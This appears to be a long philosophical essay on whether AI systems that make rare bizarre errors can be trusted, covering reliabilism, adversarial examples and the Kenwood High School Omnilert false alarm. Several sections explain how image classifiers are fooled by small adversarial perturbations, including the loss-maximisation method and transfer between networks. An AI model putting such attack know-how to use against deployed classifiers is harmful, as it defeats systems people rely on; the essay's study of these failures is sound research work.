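Humphreys suggested adding a condition to reliabilism. Researchers would first measure how far apart people judge different answers to be, so that "elephant" is close to "hippopotamus" and "cube" is a long way from both. A model would then count as reliable only if its answers never strayed too far from the truth. If $g(X)$ is the model's answer for input $X$, $t(X)$ is the correct answer and $d$ is the distance between them, the condition is

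$$d\big(g(X),\, t(X)\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } X$$

where the relevant scientific community chooses the threshold $\delta$. Rathkopf and Heinrichs turn this into a practical rule, that hospitals should use only models that satisfy it.

They also identify two difficulties. The first is that nobody could establish that a model meets the condition, because the condition covers every possible input and testers see only a sample. A model that gives an answer beyond $\delta$ for 1 in 10,000 photographs would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in a test of 30,000 randomly chosen photographs. Testers could report only that they haven't seen such an answer yet, which is roughly what they report already.

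The second difficulty is that the rule could lead hospitals to reject an accurate model that occasionally makes a bizarre error and choose a less accurate one whose errors all look sensible. If the machine that makes 10 errors per 1,000 produced one hippopotamus among them, replacing it with a model that makes 50 ordinary errors would mean 40 extra mistakes to avoid one strange one. That might be worthwhile if the strange error were catastrophic, but an error can be strange without being catastrophic.

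Someone could soften the rule to allow answers beyond $\delta$ at some very low rate. Testers could check that rate, but the rule would then be a limit on the error rate for one class of errors, and someone who favours track records could accept it without changing their view.

The other hope is to predict strange errors, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs look to Cameron Buckner's proposed theory of artefacts in machine learning. *The strangest error*, a reply on an academic blog, argues that no such theory is possible, because predicting exactly which odd patterns a model will pick up would require a general justification for reasoning from past cases to new ones, which philosophers have sought without success since Hume. This conclusion seems too strong, since the problem of induction affects every empirical science, and meteorologists can still forecast storms. The post is more convincing when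 it warns that engineers who eliminate one strange error may find another developing elsewhere.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that people should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and that knowing takes more than a true belief and a reliable source. For example, suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Their belief is true and clocks are usually reliable, but they don't know the time.

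Vandenburgh explains the failure with a condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it is also true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. If the person had looked at the clock a minute later, they would still have believed it was 8:14 and would have been wrong, so the belief was unsafe.

The same test can expose a machine that succeeds for the wrong reason. Vandenburgh describes a program that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. The collections also differed in how much space appeared above the patients' shoulders, and the program learned to use that difference. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues tested such programs on images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the programs performed worse. Even when such a program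 diagnosed a patient correctly, it could easily have been wrong if the patient had stood a little differently.

A machine can consult an irrelevant feature and still be safe. Suppose a program must report whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number $y$, which is 0 or 1 as well. It computes

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and reports 1 whenever $z$ is above 0.5. When $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3. The program uses $y$ in its calculation but always gives the right answer, so finding an odd feature in a machine's workings is a reason to test further and doesn't settle whether to trust it.

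Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes a factory with a known defect rate of one widget in 1,000. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK" without looking, so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector and is right 997 times in 1,000. Smith is right more often, but only Jones can know that a particular widget is sound, because Smith would have stamped it "OK" even if it were defective.

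This is a problem for anyone who counts only the overall share of right answers. Counting missed defects and false alarms separately makes it much less of a problem, because Smith misses every defect and Jones misses only about three in a thousand. But Jones also raises many false alarms. Among a million widgets, 1,000 are defective. She finds about 997 of these but also rejects about 2,997 sound widgets, so when she says "defective", she is wrong three times out of four. Her verdict is a good reason to test the widget again, but not to throw it away.

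Vandenburgh's account sets a stricter standard than a simple success rate, but it gives the argument from strange errors less support than one might expect. He denies that such errors are unique to machines. A driver who mistakes a convincing papier-mâché front for a barn has also made a strange error, given what the object is made of. He argues that knowledge depends on how likely people are to meet such cases. A model that an attacker could fool can still be a source of knowledge where attacks are very unlikely, just as people can learn about barns by looking at them in a county with no fakes.

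He suggests that a situation counts as similar if its probability, given the machine's output, is above some threshold. For example, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid can give safe diagnoses where SARS is extremely rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patients it correctly diagnoses with Covid could easily have had SARS instead. On this reading, safety requires something close to a low error rate among the cases a user actually faces, which reliabilists who measure success over a narrow range already require.

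### Responding to a howler

Humphreys used the term "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-errors, for errors like Roger's. They are too rare to change the success rate but, in his view, serious enough that the system no longer counts as a source of knowledge. Durán thinks this is a real challenge to reliabilism and offers four conditions in response. He presents them as a way to prevent SIS-errors, but they are mostly about how users should respond when one occurs.

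The first condition deals with random faults. If an algorithm makes the same egregious error in two or more independent runs under similar conditions, users should treat the error as systematic. If the error doesn't recur, they may put it down to "epistemic bad luck" and keep their opinion of the algorithm. This suits software with an element of chance, but a trained image classifier normally performs the same calculations each time on the same image. It would report the same hippopotamus on every run, so the error would rarely count as bad luck. Sometimes a second run is impossible. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds into a flight because its software failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space, although the same code had worked on Ariane 4. Durán accepts that nobody should dismiss such a failure as bad luck.

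The other three conditions concern Durán's reliability indicators, the kinds of evidence beyond the success rate that support trust in an algorithm. Some indicators hold only in certain circumstances. Those for the face-recognition system, for example, stopped holding when people wore surgical masks. Durán advises suspending trust until the original conditions return or engineers adapt the system, as people do with their own eyesight in fog. If an indicator is the wrong one, users must replace it when a better one is available. He would replace the facial measurements in the supposed criminal detector with measures based on theories of why people commit crimes.

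The hardest case is an indicator that nobody thought of. NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán proposes giving debate among doctors and scientists enough weight to override the other indicators, and cross-checking outputs in critical cases. That depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Kathryn had already suffered the consequences by the time anyone did.

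Durán acknowledges that his conditions probably won't cover every case. He also worries that withdrawing trust after a single SIS-error would do more harm than good, since some errors of this kind are inevitable. This is a long-standing objection to Descartes's rule, and Durán is right to raise it.

The examples also suggest that the term "SIS-error" covers two different kinds of error. Kathryn's case was serious but easy to understand, and a careless clerk could have made the same mistake. Roger's was bizarre but harmed nobody.

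### Weighing errors by harm

Seriousness is the easier of the two to deal with, because a reliabilist can give each error a cost and add up the costs. Take the oncologist's 50 errors per 1,000 patients and the machine's 10. If every error costs 1, the machine is far better, with a total of 10 against 50. But if the machine's errors are severe and cost 10 each, the totals are

$$50 \times 1 = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 10 = 100$$

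and the oncologist comes out ahead. The ranking reverses as soon as the machine's average error costs more than five times as much as hers. So the simplest version of the view that only the error rate matters is wrong, but the correction still consists of counting.

Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) that a model's good record can justify believing its output without morally justifying a decision based on it. If a risk score leads to a longer prison sentence, the prisoner needs some way to contest the score and someone to hold accountable. This is a strong objection to courts acting on success rates alone, but it applies to ordinary errors as much as to bizarre ones.

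A bizarre error isn't necessarily more harmful than an ordinary one, and can be less harmful because it is easier to notice. Someone who sees a photograph wrongly labelled "hippopotamus" will correct it at once, whereas the label "terrier" may stay under a picture of a spaniel for years. This advantage disappears when nobody looks at the input, for example because another program acts on the label directly, or when the user doesn't know the right answer, like a doctor who relies on the system to find out what a scan shows.

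### What unpredictability adds

Once people have counted the harm, the best remaining case for giving strangeness extra weight is that strange errors are hard to predict. Anyone who adds up costs needs a list of the errors that can happen and an estimate of how often each occurs. Suppose a test on 1,000 patients finds 10 errors from the machine, each with a cost of 1. The machine also makes another kind of error, once in 10,000 patients, that costs 1,000. On average this adds 100 to the cost per 1,000 patients, which makes the machine worse than the oncologist's total of 50. Yet the chance that the test includes no such error is

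$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

An oncologist might also make a rare and terrible mistake, but hospitals have long experience of doctors and some idea of what those mistakes are. They have much less experience of AI systems. A strange error suggests that a system can fail in other ways that hospitals don't know about, even if that error did no damage.

Predictable errors are also easier to guard against. Suppose one system makes 50 errors per 1,000 images, all among the 100 blurriest, and another makes 10 errors scattered at random. A clinic has a specialist who can check 100 of the images. If the clinic knows that the first system's errors are all among the blurriest images, it can send those to the specialist, who can catch all 50. With the second system, the clinic can't tell which images to send, so the specialist will catch about one error and miss nine.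 The first system is therefore the better one to use, even though it makes five times as many errors.

Trust should depend on how well people can tell when a system will fail, and the strangeness of its errors is only a rough guide to that. A network might always call cubes of a certain texture hippopotamuses, which would be bizarre but easy to plan for once someone had noticed. Jones's errors with the widget detector are ordinary, yet attempts to find their causes have failed. People can also get better at predicting a system's failures as they study it.

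Rathkopf, the philosopher who helped to define strange errors, has since moved in this direction. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) defends a form of reliabilism for scientific AI. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, and the program sometimes invents a compact one for them. Its developers trained it to do this less often but couldn't stop it entirely. They also had it estimate the accuracy of each part of its prediction, and tested these estimates on proteins it had not trained on. Low scores were a good sign of the shapeless stretches, so a biologist can treat those parts with caution and use the rest of the structure.

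Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) disputes the reliabilist approach to opaque systems. As Rathkopf reports the objection, rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, and nobody can generally trace a neural network's error to a particular step. Rathkopf replies that scientists don't need to find the source of an error if they know enough about the conditions in which it occurs. That seems right for AlphaFold 3, but he adds that it depends on already knowing a good deal about the subject. Biologists knew that some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and roughly what those stretches look like. In a field without such knowledge, a bizarre error is a better reason for caution, because nobody can say which other outputs have the same fault.

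## The view that the machine detects real patterns that people cannot see

Some researchers think that many of the errors that look bizarre to people are responses to real patterns in the picture. On their view, a network that calls a panda a gibbon may be detecting a pattern that people cannot see but that is associated with gibbons in ordinary photographs. The error would then come from the same sensitivity that makes the network accurate, and people would have less reason to count it as a fault.

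### How a small change alters the answer

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published a famous adversarial example in 2014. They took a photograph that a network had correctly labelled a panda and added a faint pattern to it. People could see no difference, but the network now labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

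Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the right label gets a low probability. Someone making an adversarial example leaves the weights alone and looks for a change to the picture that pushes the loss up:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A common limit is a change of 8 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

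A tiny change can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each of 150,000 colour values, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Moving every value by 1/255 at random typically shifts the total by about 0.015, because the effects nearly cancel. Moving every value by the same amount in whichever direction raises the total shifts it by

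$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

which is nearly 400 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but small differences can build up through their layers in a similar way.

This explains how the trick can work, but not why networks become so sensitive to it. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs and different training pictures, and they often give the same wrong label. This is evidence against the cause researchers first suspected, which was overfitting, meaning that a network had memorised accidental noise in its training pictures. If overfitting were the cause, each network should have its own weaknesses.

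### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share these weaknesses because they learn the same real patterns. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the most damaging change allowed:

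$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose a feature is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, matching the labels. If the change can move the feature by only 0.1, its product with the label can fall from 1 to 0.9, and the feature still indicates the right animal. If the change can move it by 3, the product can fall to −2, and the feature then indicates the wrong animal. In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas gave the example of a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels, whereas a very faint pattern that gives away the class is easy to hide or replace. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two because it rewards whatever helps predict the label.

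To test whether fragile features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that an ordinary network would put it in a chosen class. They then relabelled each picture with that class. To a person, the pictures looked like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with a simplified version of the large photograph collection ImageNet, sorted into nine groups of animals.

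| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original categories are breeds of dog.)

The most convincing result comes from the fixed rule, which labeled every picture of a dog "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like to people would label new dogs as frogs and get nearly everything wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns, which indicated frogs both in the altered pictures of dogs and in pictures of real frogs.

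The random-label result has another possible explanation, which is that the alterations might slightly strengthen features that survive small changes. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. Goh found no sign of this effect in the fixed-rule version, according to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Goh and another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, doubted the original result at first, but each reproduced it with their own code.

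Ilyas and colleagues also tried removing the fragile features. They first used adversarial training, in which a network learns to resist alterations by training on altered pictures with the right labels. They then rebuilt each training picture to keep the features this resistant network used and, as far as possible, no others. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures got 85.4% of normal photographs right, compared with 95.25% for one trained on the originals. On pictures weakly altered to fool it, the network trained on rebuilt pictures scored 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for the other.

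Much of the loss of almost ten points may come from rebuilding the pictures rather than from giving up useful information. Accuracy also fell, to 87.7%, when the researchers rebuilt the pictures to keep the features of an ordinary network, including fragile ones. The adversarially trained network is probably a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by giving up that information. It scored 90.8%, about 4.4 points below the ordinary network.

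### Leaks between networks

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the wrong-label experiment has a more ordinary explanation. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training pictures and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered pictures and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on normal photographs. In another experiment, a network that could read handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then read 91% of real digits correctly.

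Wallace's explanation is that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. If Wallace is right, the altered pictures in the original experiment might work just because they transfer the first network's behavior to the second.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It can pick up the first network's features, but these would not help with new photographs unless they reflected real patterns. For example, a half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green. A second network could learn from that mistake to connect green with frogs, and would then get some real frogs right.

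The reply seems right on the main point, but Wallace's results make the experiment less mysterious. Although the second network was trained without correct labels, the first was trained with plenty of them, and what it learned reached the second through the alterations and the labels.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives a stronger reply to Wallace. Nakkiran made alterations that fooled the network they targeted 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard alterations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these alterations, the resulting network got only 2.5% of normal photographs right, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used standard alterations. The labels on these pictures also matched a trained network's answers, so the experiment should have worked if matching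 labels were enough to pass on that network's knowledge.

Nakkiran's result also limits the claim about real patterns, because it shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of one network, or "bugs". Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the training labels wrong. A tiny change could flip its answer on almost every test picture, although a simple brightness rule would have withstood a change 90 times as large. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it.

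Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to find out how common each kind is. They compared the attacked network with four others with the same design and training but different random starting weights. If the alteration also changed the others' answers, it had probably changed a real feature of the data. Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used fragile features. The two kinds also behaved differently when the researchers randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. Standard adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time, but examples designed not to carry over to other networks went back to the right label about 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think most cases lie on a spectrum between the two.

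Fragile features may also be less strange than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that these features typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can interpret. For example, a feature might respond to a fine texture that usually appears with a dog's ear.

### Artefacts

Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, thinks the machine could be detecting artefacts rather than real patterns or random noise. Artefacts are regular, repeatable patterns produced when an instrument interacts with the world. Lens flare is one example. The bright spots in the photograph are not objects in the scene, but they aren't random, and people can use them to work out something about where the light came from.

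The Doppler effect shows how an artefact can both mislead and inform. Suppose a train travelling at 30 metres per second sounds a horn at 400 hertz. With sound moving at 340 metres per second, a person beside the track hears

$$400 \times \frac{340}{340 - 30} \approx 439 \text{ Hz} \qquad \text{and then} \qquad 400 \times \frac{340}{340 + 30} \approx 368 \text{ Hz}$$

as the train approaches and then moves away. Someone who knows nothing about the effect could conclude that the horn changes its note. Someone who understands it can use the two notes to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the same principle to measure moving sources.

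Buckner also uses an example from mathematics, closer to what networks do. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

$$S_n(t) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)t\big)}{2k-1}$$

Just after the jump, the sum of waves overshoots, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it, and with 125 waves it is still about as high as with five. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is a good guide to where the signal jumps but not to how high the signal is. In a recording of a heartbeat, it could help a doctor pick out the beats, but an engineer who used it to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

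Whether a pattern is safe to use depends partly on the purpose. Buckner concludes that discarding fragile patterns has drawbacks and that using them naively is dangerous, at least until people understand where they come from. The patterns might not be artefacts. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in each other's feathers that are invisible to most people, and a network may likewise detect something real. Buckner speculates that AI's success in predicting how proteins fold depends partly on such patterns.

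A good record isn't enough to justify relying on a pattern, an argument Buckner takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green, yet nobody expects emeralds found after that date to be blue. Past cases fit both descriptions equally well, so something else must justify relying on one and not the other. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has tuned people to notice similarities that tend to last. A network's fragile features have no such evolutionary history, though Quine also expected mature science to outgrow people's natural sense of similarity.

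Researchers have traced one artefact of neural networks to its source. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures because of a setting in the method they used to enlarge images, and changing the method reduced the problem. For patterns nobody has explained, Buckner recommends sorting them into types and checking whether networks with different designs find the same ones. Adversarial examples often carry over between networks, which is some evidence that the patterns are real, but this evidence is weakened because networks can share design choices that produce the same artefact, just as many cameras produce lens flare.

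Buckner's advice is harder for a hospital to follow than for a scientist, who can refuse to build a theory on an unexplained pattern. A hospital that uses a classifier relies on all of its patterns at once, usually without knowing what they are. The hospital can still limit its use of the classifier to the conditions under which it has performed well.

### Whether people respond to the same patterns

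If people responded to these patterns too, the errors would look less alien. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers had given ten networks an extra layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then altered some of the pictures to make those networks give the wrong answer.

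Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to rule out simple explanations. In one, they turned the added pattern upside down, so that it spoiled the picture about as much but no longer matched the animal. In the other, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane carrying a pattern that networks associate with dogs. They concluded that the patterns influenced people's choices. However, they had made the changes large enough to notice, at 32 steps on the 255-step scale, whereas the change to the panda was less than one step. People with unlimited time still recognised the animals correctly.

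Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 nonsense patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects and asked them, with no time limit, which of two labels the machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 98% of them did better than chance. When the two labels were the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob, 91% of people still tended to pick the first. Even with pictures resembling television static, 81% matched labels to pictures better than chance.

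Buckner reports that Zhou and Firestone suggest networks capture what a thing looks like but never learned to distinguish this from what it is. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier that must choose a label cannot express that difference.

The evidence for this agreement has not held up well. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds the agreement weak and highly variable across people and pictures. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the small number of answers on offer. In five further experiments that controlled for the choice of pictures, the answers available and other details, agreement fell almost to chance. People seldom agreed even on pictures that several networks confidently labelled the same way. Zhou and Firestone's results may therefore reflect how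 people guess more than any similarity between human and machine vision. Elsayed and colleagues' controls make their result harder to dismiss, but it concerns visible changes and very brief glimpses. Neither study gives much reason to think that people respond to whatever made the network label a panda as a gibbon.

### Resistance to altered pictures in 2026

Networks have become much harder to fool, but they are still far from reliable under attack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most resistant network on CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of normal pictures right and 75.28% of altered ones. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a different network of the same basic design at the top.) The averages for the three main tests are much lower:

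| Test | Largest change per colour value | Accuracy on normal pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Points lost on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 of 255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 of 255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 of 255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The last column compares each network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. Bunzel had to use approximate matches for about half of the 186 networks, but the ImageNet comparisons are all direct. A resistant network beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each time by less than half a point.

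These scores cover one narrow kind of attack, and earlier scores were often too high. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when researchers retested more than 50 defended networks with a standard set of attacks, most were more than ten points less resistant than claimed. Another test combined nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and in the worst case the defended networks did worse than random guessing. In Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models*, Alex Robey of Carnegie Mellon University says progress has flattened, with no significant breakthrough in five years.

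Ilyas and colleagues' theory roughly predicts the lasting loss of accuracy, since a network that ignores fragile patterns has less information to work with. If all adversarial examples were bugs, better engineering might remove them without reducing accuracy. But the loss doesn't prove the theory, because resistant networks may also need more training pictures than researchers have given them.

### Acting on a fragile pattern

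Ilyas and colleagues' results led some people to reject the word "hallucination" for these errors. Louise Matsakis wrote in Wired, as quoted by MIT News, that the algorithms are "not hallucinating—they're seeing something that people don't". She is partly right, because these errors are illusions, like the school bus taken for an ostrich, whether a real pattern or a bug caused them. "Hallucination" fits better when a network reports an armadillo in a picture of static, where there is no animal to misread. Even when a network detects a real pattern, its answer can be wrong. A pattern that usually goes with gibbons is some evidence of a gibbon, but it is misleading in this photograph.

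In ordinary use, a real pattern is safer to rely on than a quirk because it helps the network get new pictures right. Under attack it can be worse, because an alteration that exploits a real pattern is likely to fool other networks too, while one that exploits a quirk usually works on only one. Ordinary image processing can also cause errors. Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that filtering fine detail out of images made networks less accurate, so a program that compresses or smooths scans might remove patterns a classifier needs, and a radiologist looking at the smoothed scan would be unable to see that they were missing.

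How much this matters depends on how often someone tampers with the pictures. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests, the ordinary network got 95.25% of normal pictures right and none of the strongly altered ones, while the adversarially trained network got 90.83% and 70.9%. If a share $a$ of all pictures are altered, the two are equally accurate when

$$95.25\,(1-a) = 90.83\,(1-a) + 70.9\,a$$

which gives an $a$ of about 6%. Below that, the network that uses fragile patterns makes fewer mistakes. A program that sorts holiday photographs is probably far below it. One that screens uploads for banned images may well be above it, because the people sending those images want it to fail.

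## The view that trust belongs to the checks around the machine

A hospital that buys a scan-reading program also has to decide who reads its reports, which scores send a scan to a second radiologist, and who may overrule the result. The Swedish screening trial tested a set of decisions like these along with the software. Some people conclude that we should ask whether to trust the whole arrangement of people, thresholds and rules around the machine, rather than the machine itself. On this view, a bizarre error matters mainly if those checks fail to catch it.

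### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. Someone who trusts a friend's word makes no effort to confirm it, and a climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about it and concentrates on moving. Rathkopf and Heinrichs take up this account in *Trustworthy AI* because other theories of trust require capacities they think AI systems lack. Some philosophers hold that trusting people means presuming they have some goodwill. Others hold that trust depends on feedback, in which people who receive trust become readier to give it. Nguyen's account requires neither goodwill nor feedback, since it also covers trust in ropes, which are capable of neither.

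Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject trustworthiness as a goal for AI. Systems that sort people into categories can reinforce existing biases, so somebody has to keep watching what they do. One could reply that a whole society might trust a technology even if no single official should. Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer that a technology that deserved a whole society's trust would also deserve the trust of at least one person who decides how to deploy or regulate it, and none of those people has the right to ignore what it does.

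Most people don't make such decisions, though. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that it would be good if most people, most of the time, could forget about the regulation of AI. Those people would be trusting the social infrastructure that manages the technology. Trusting a prison system is different from trusting a prisoner, and they complain that the European Union's expert group on AI blurred the same distinction in its ethics guidelines by treating trust in the technology and trust in the surrounding institutions as one thing.

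This argument establishes that somebody must keep checking, but not how much. If trust comes in degrees, the unquestioning attitude Nguyen describes is the far end of the scale, and a doctor could reasonably act on most of a program's reports while a colleague audits a sample. The machine's own errors also still matter, because reviewers who can handle ten false alarms a week may be unable to handle a thousand.

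### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

In 2023, schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, began using Omnilert, software that searches footage from existing security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety staff in the school system review each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for awareness. Before an alert reaches the school system, Omnilert's own monitoring staff review what the software has flagged, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026).

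On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student called Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. The school system's timeline runs as follows:

- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert.
- By 7:06 two of the school system's safety managers and a school-safety facilitator from the county police had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. Because it was after hours, that officer called the local precinct.
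- At 7:23 the first police officer arrived, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

Allen, who had no gun, told a local television station that the police pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, describes the office's account of how the principal missed the cancellation. The alert came as a text message with a link to a video, which the principal opened, watched and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone this way could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact the safety staff and hearing from the police that they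 had cleared the school grounds.

The principal did look at the evidence, which is what people usually mean when they ask for a human check. Looking harder at the picture made things worse, because the principal needed to know that three people had already settled the question, and the picture didn't show that.

The inspector general also found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, and that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Staff said principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, holding training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations.

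The report concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, and hadn't simply mistaken a crisp packet for a gun. The company said the lighting made the packet look like a gun. The error was an illusion rather than a hallucination, because the software misread a real object, and it isn't especially strange.

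Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software considers objects and not a person's race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because a program can ignore race and still make more mistakes with dark skin, for instance in poor light. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would show whether it does. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Even proof that the detector was perfectly fair wouldn't answer that question, because a person decided to call.

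### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Much of the sequence is undisputed because the school system published the times of the alert, the cancellation and the principal's call. Other points come from the complaint, and no court has ruled on them.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, says on its page *Omnilert* that the company's human reviewers missed the software's mistake and forwarded the alert. The complaint also alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot without verifying that the alert was still active. Matthews reports a further allegation that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. (How often such a figure is right is a question of calibration.) Simpson (2026), in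 *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, retells the complaint's account of the police stop, in which eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. After finding nothing, one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert."

Omnilert has maintained that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for people to review. That fairly describes the software's purpose, and it relies on the view that trust belongs to the checks. But under the same view, it is a poor defence of the whole arrangement. If armed officers still arrive when the detector works as designed and reviewers cancel the alert within two minutes, the fault lies in how the parts work together, and somebody has to be responsible for how they do.

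### What "fewer than 1%" means

The complaint, citing the inspector general, alleges that more than 99% of Omnilert's alerts in the county were false positives. The inspector general reported more specifically that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

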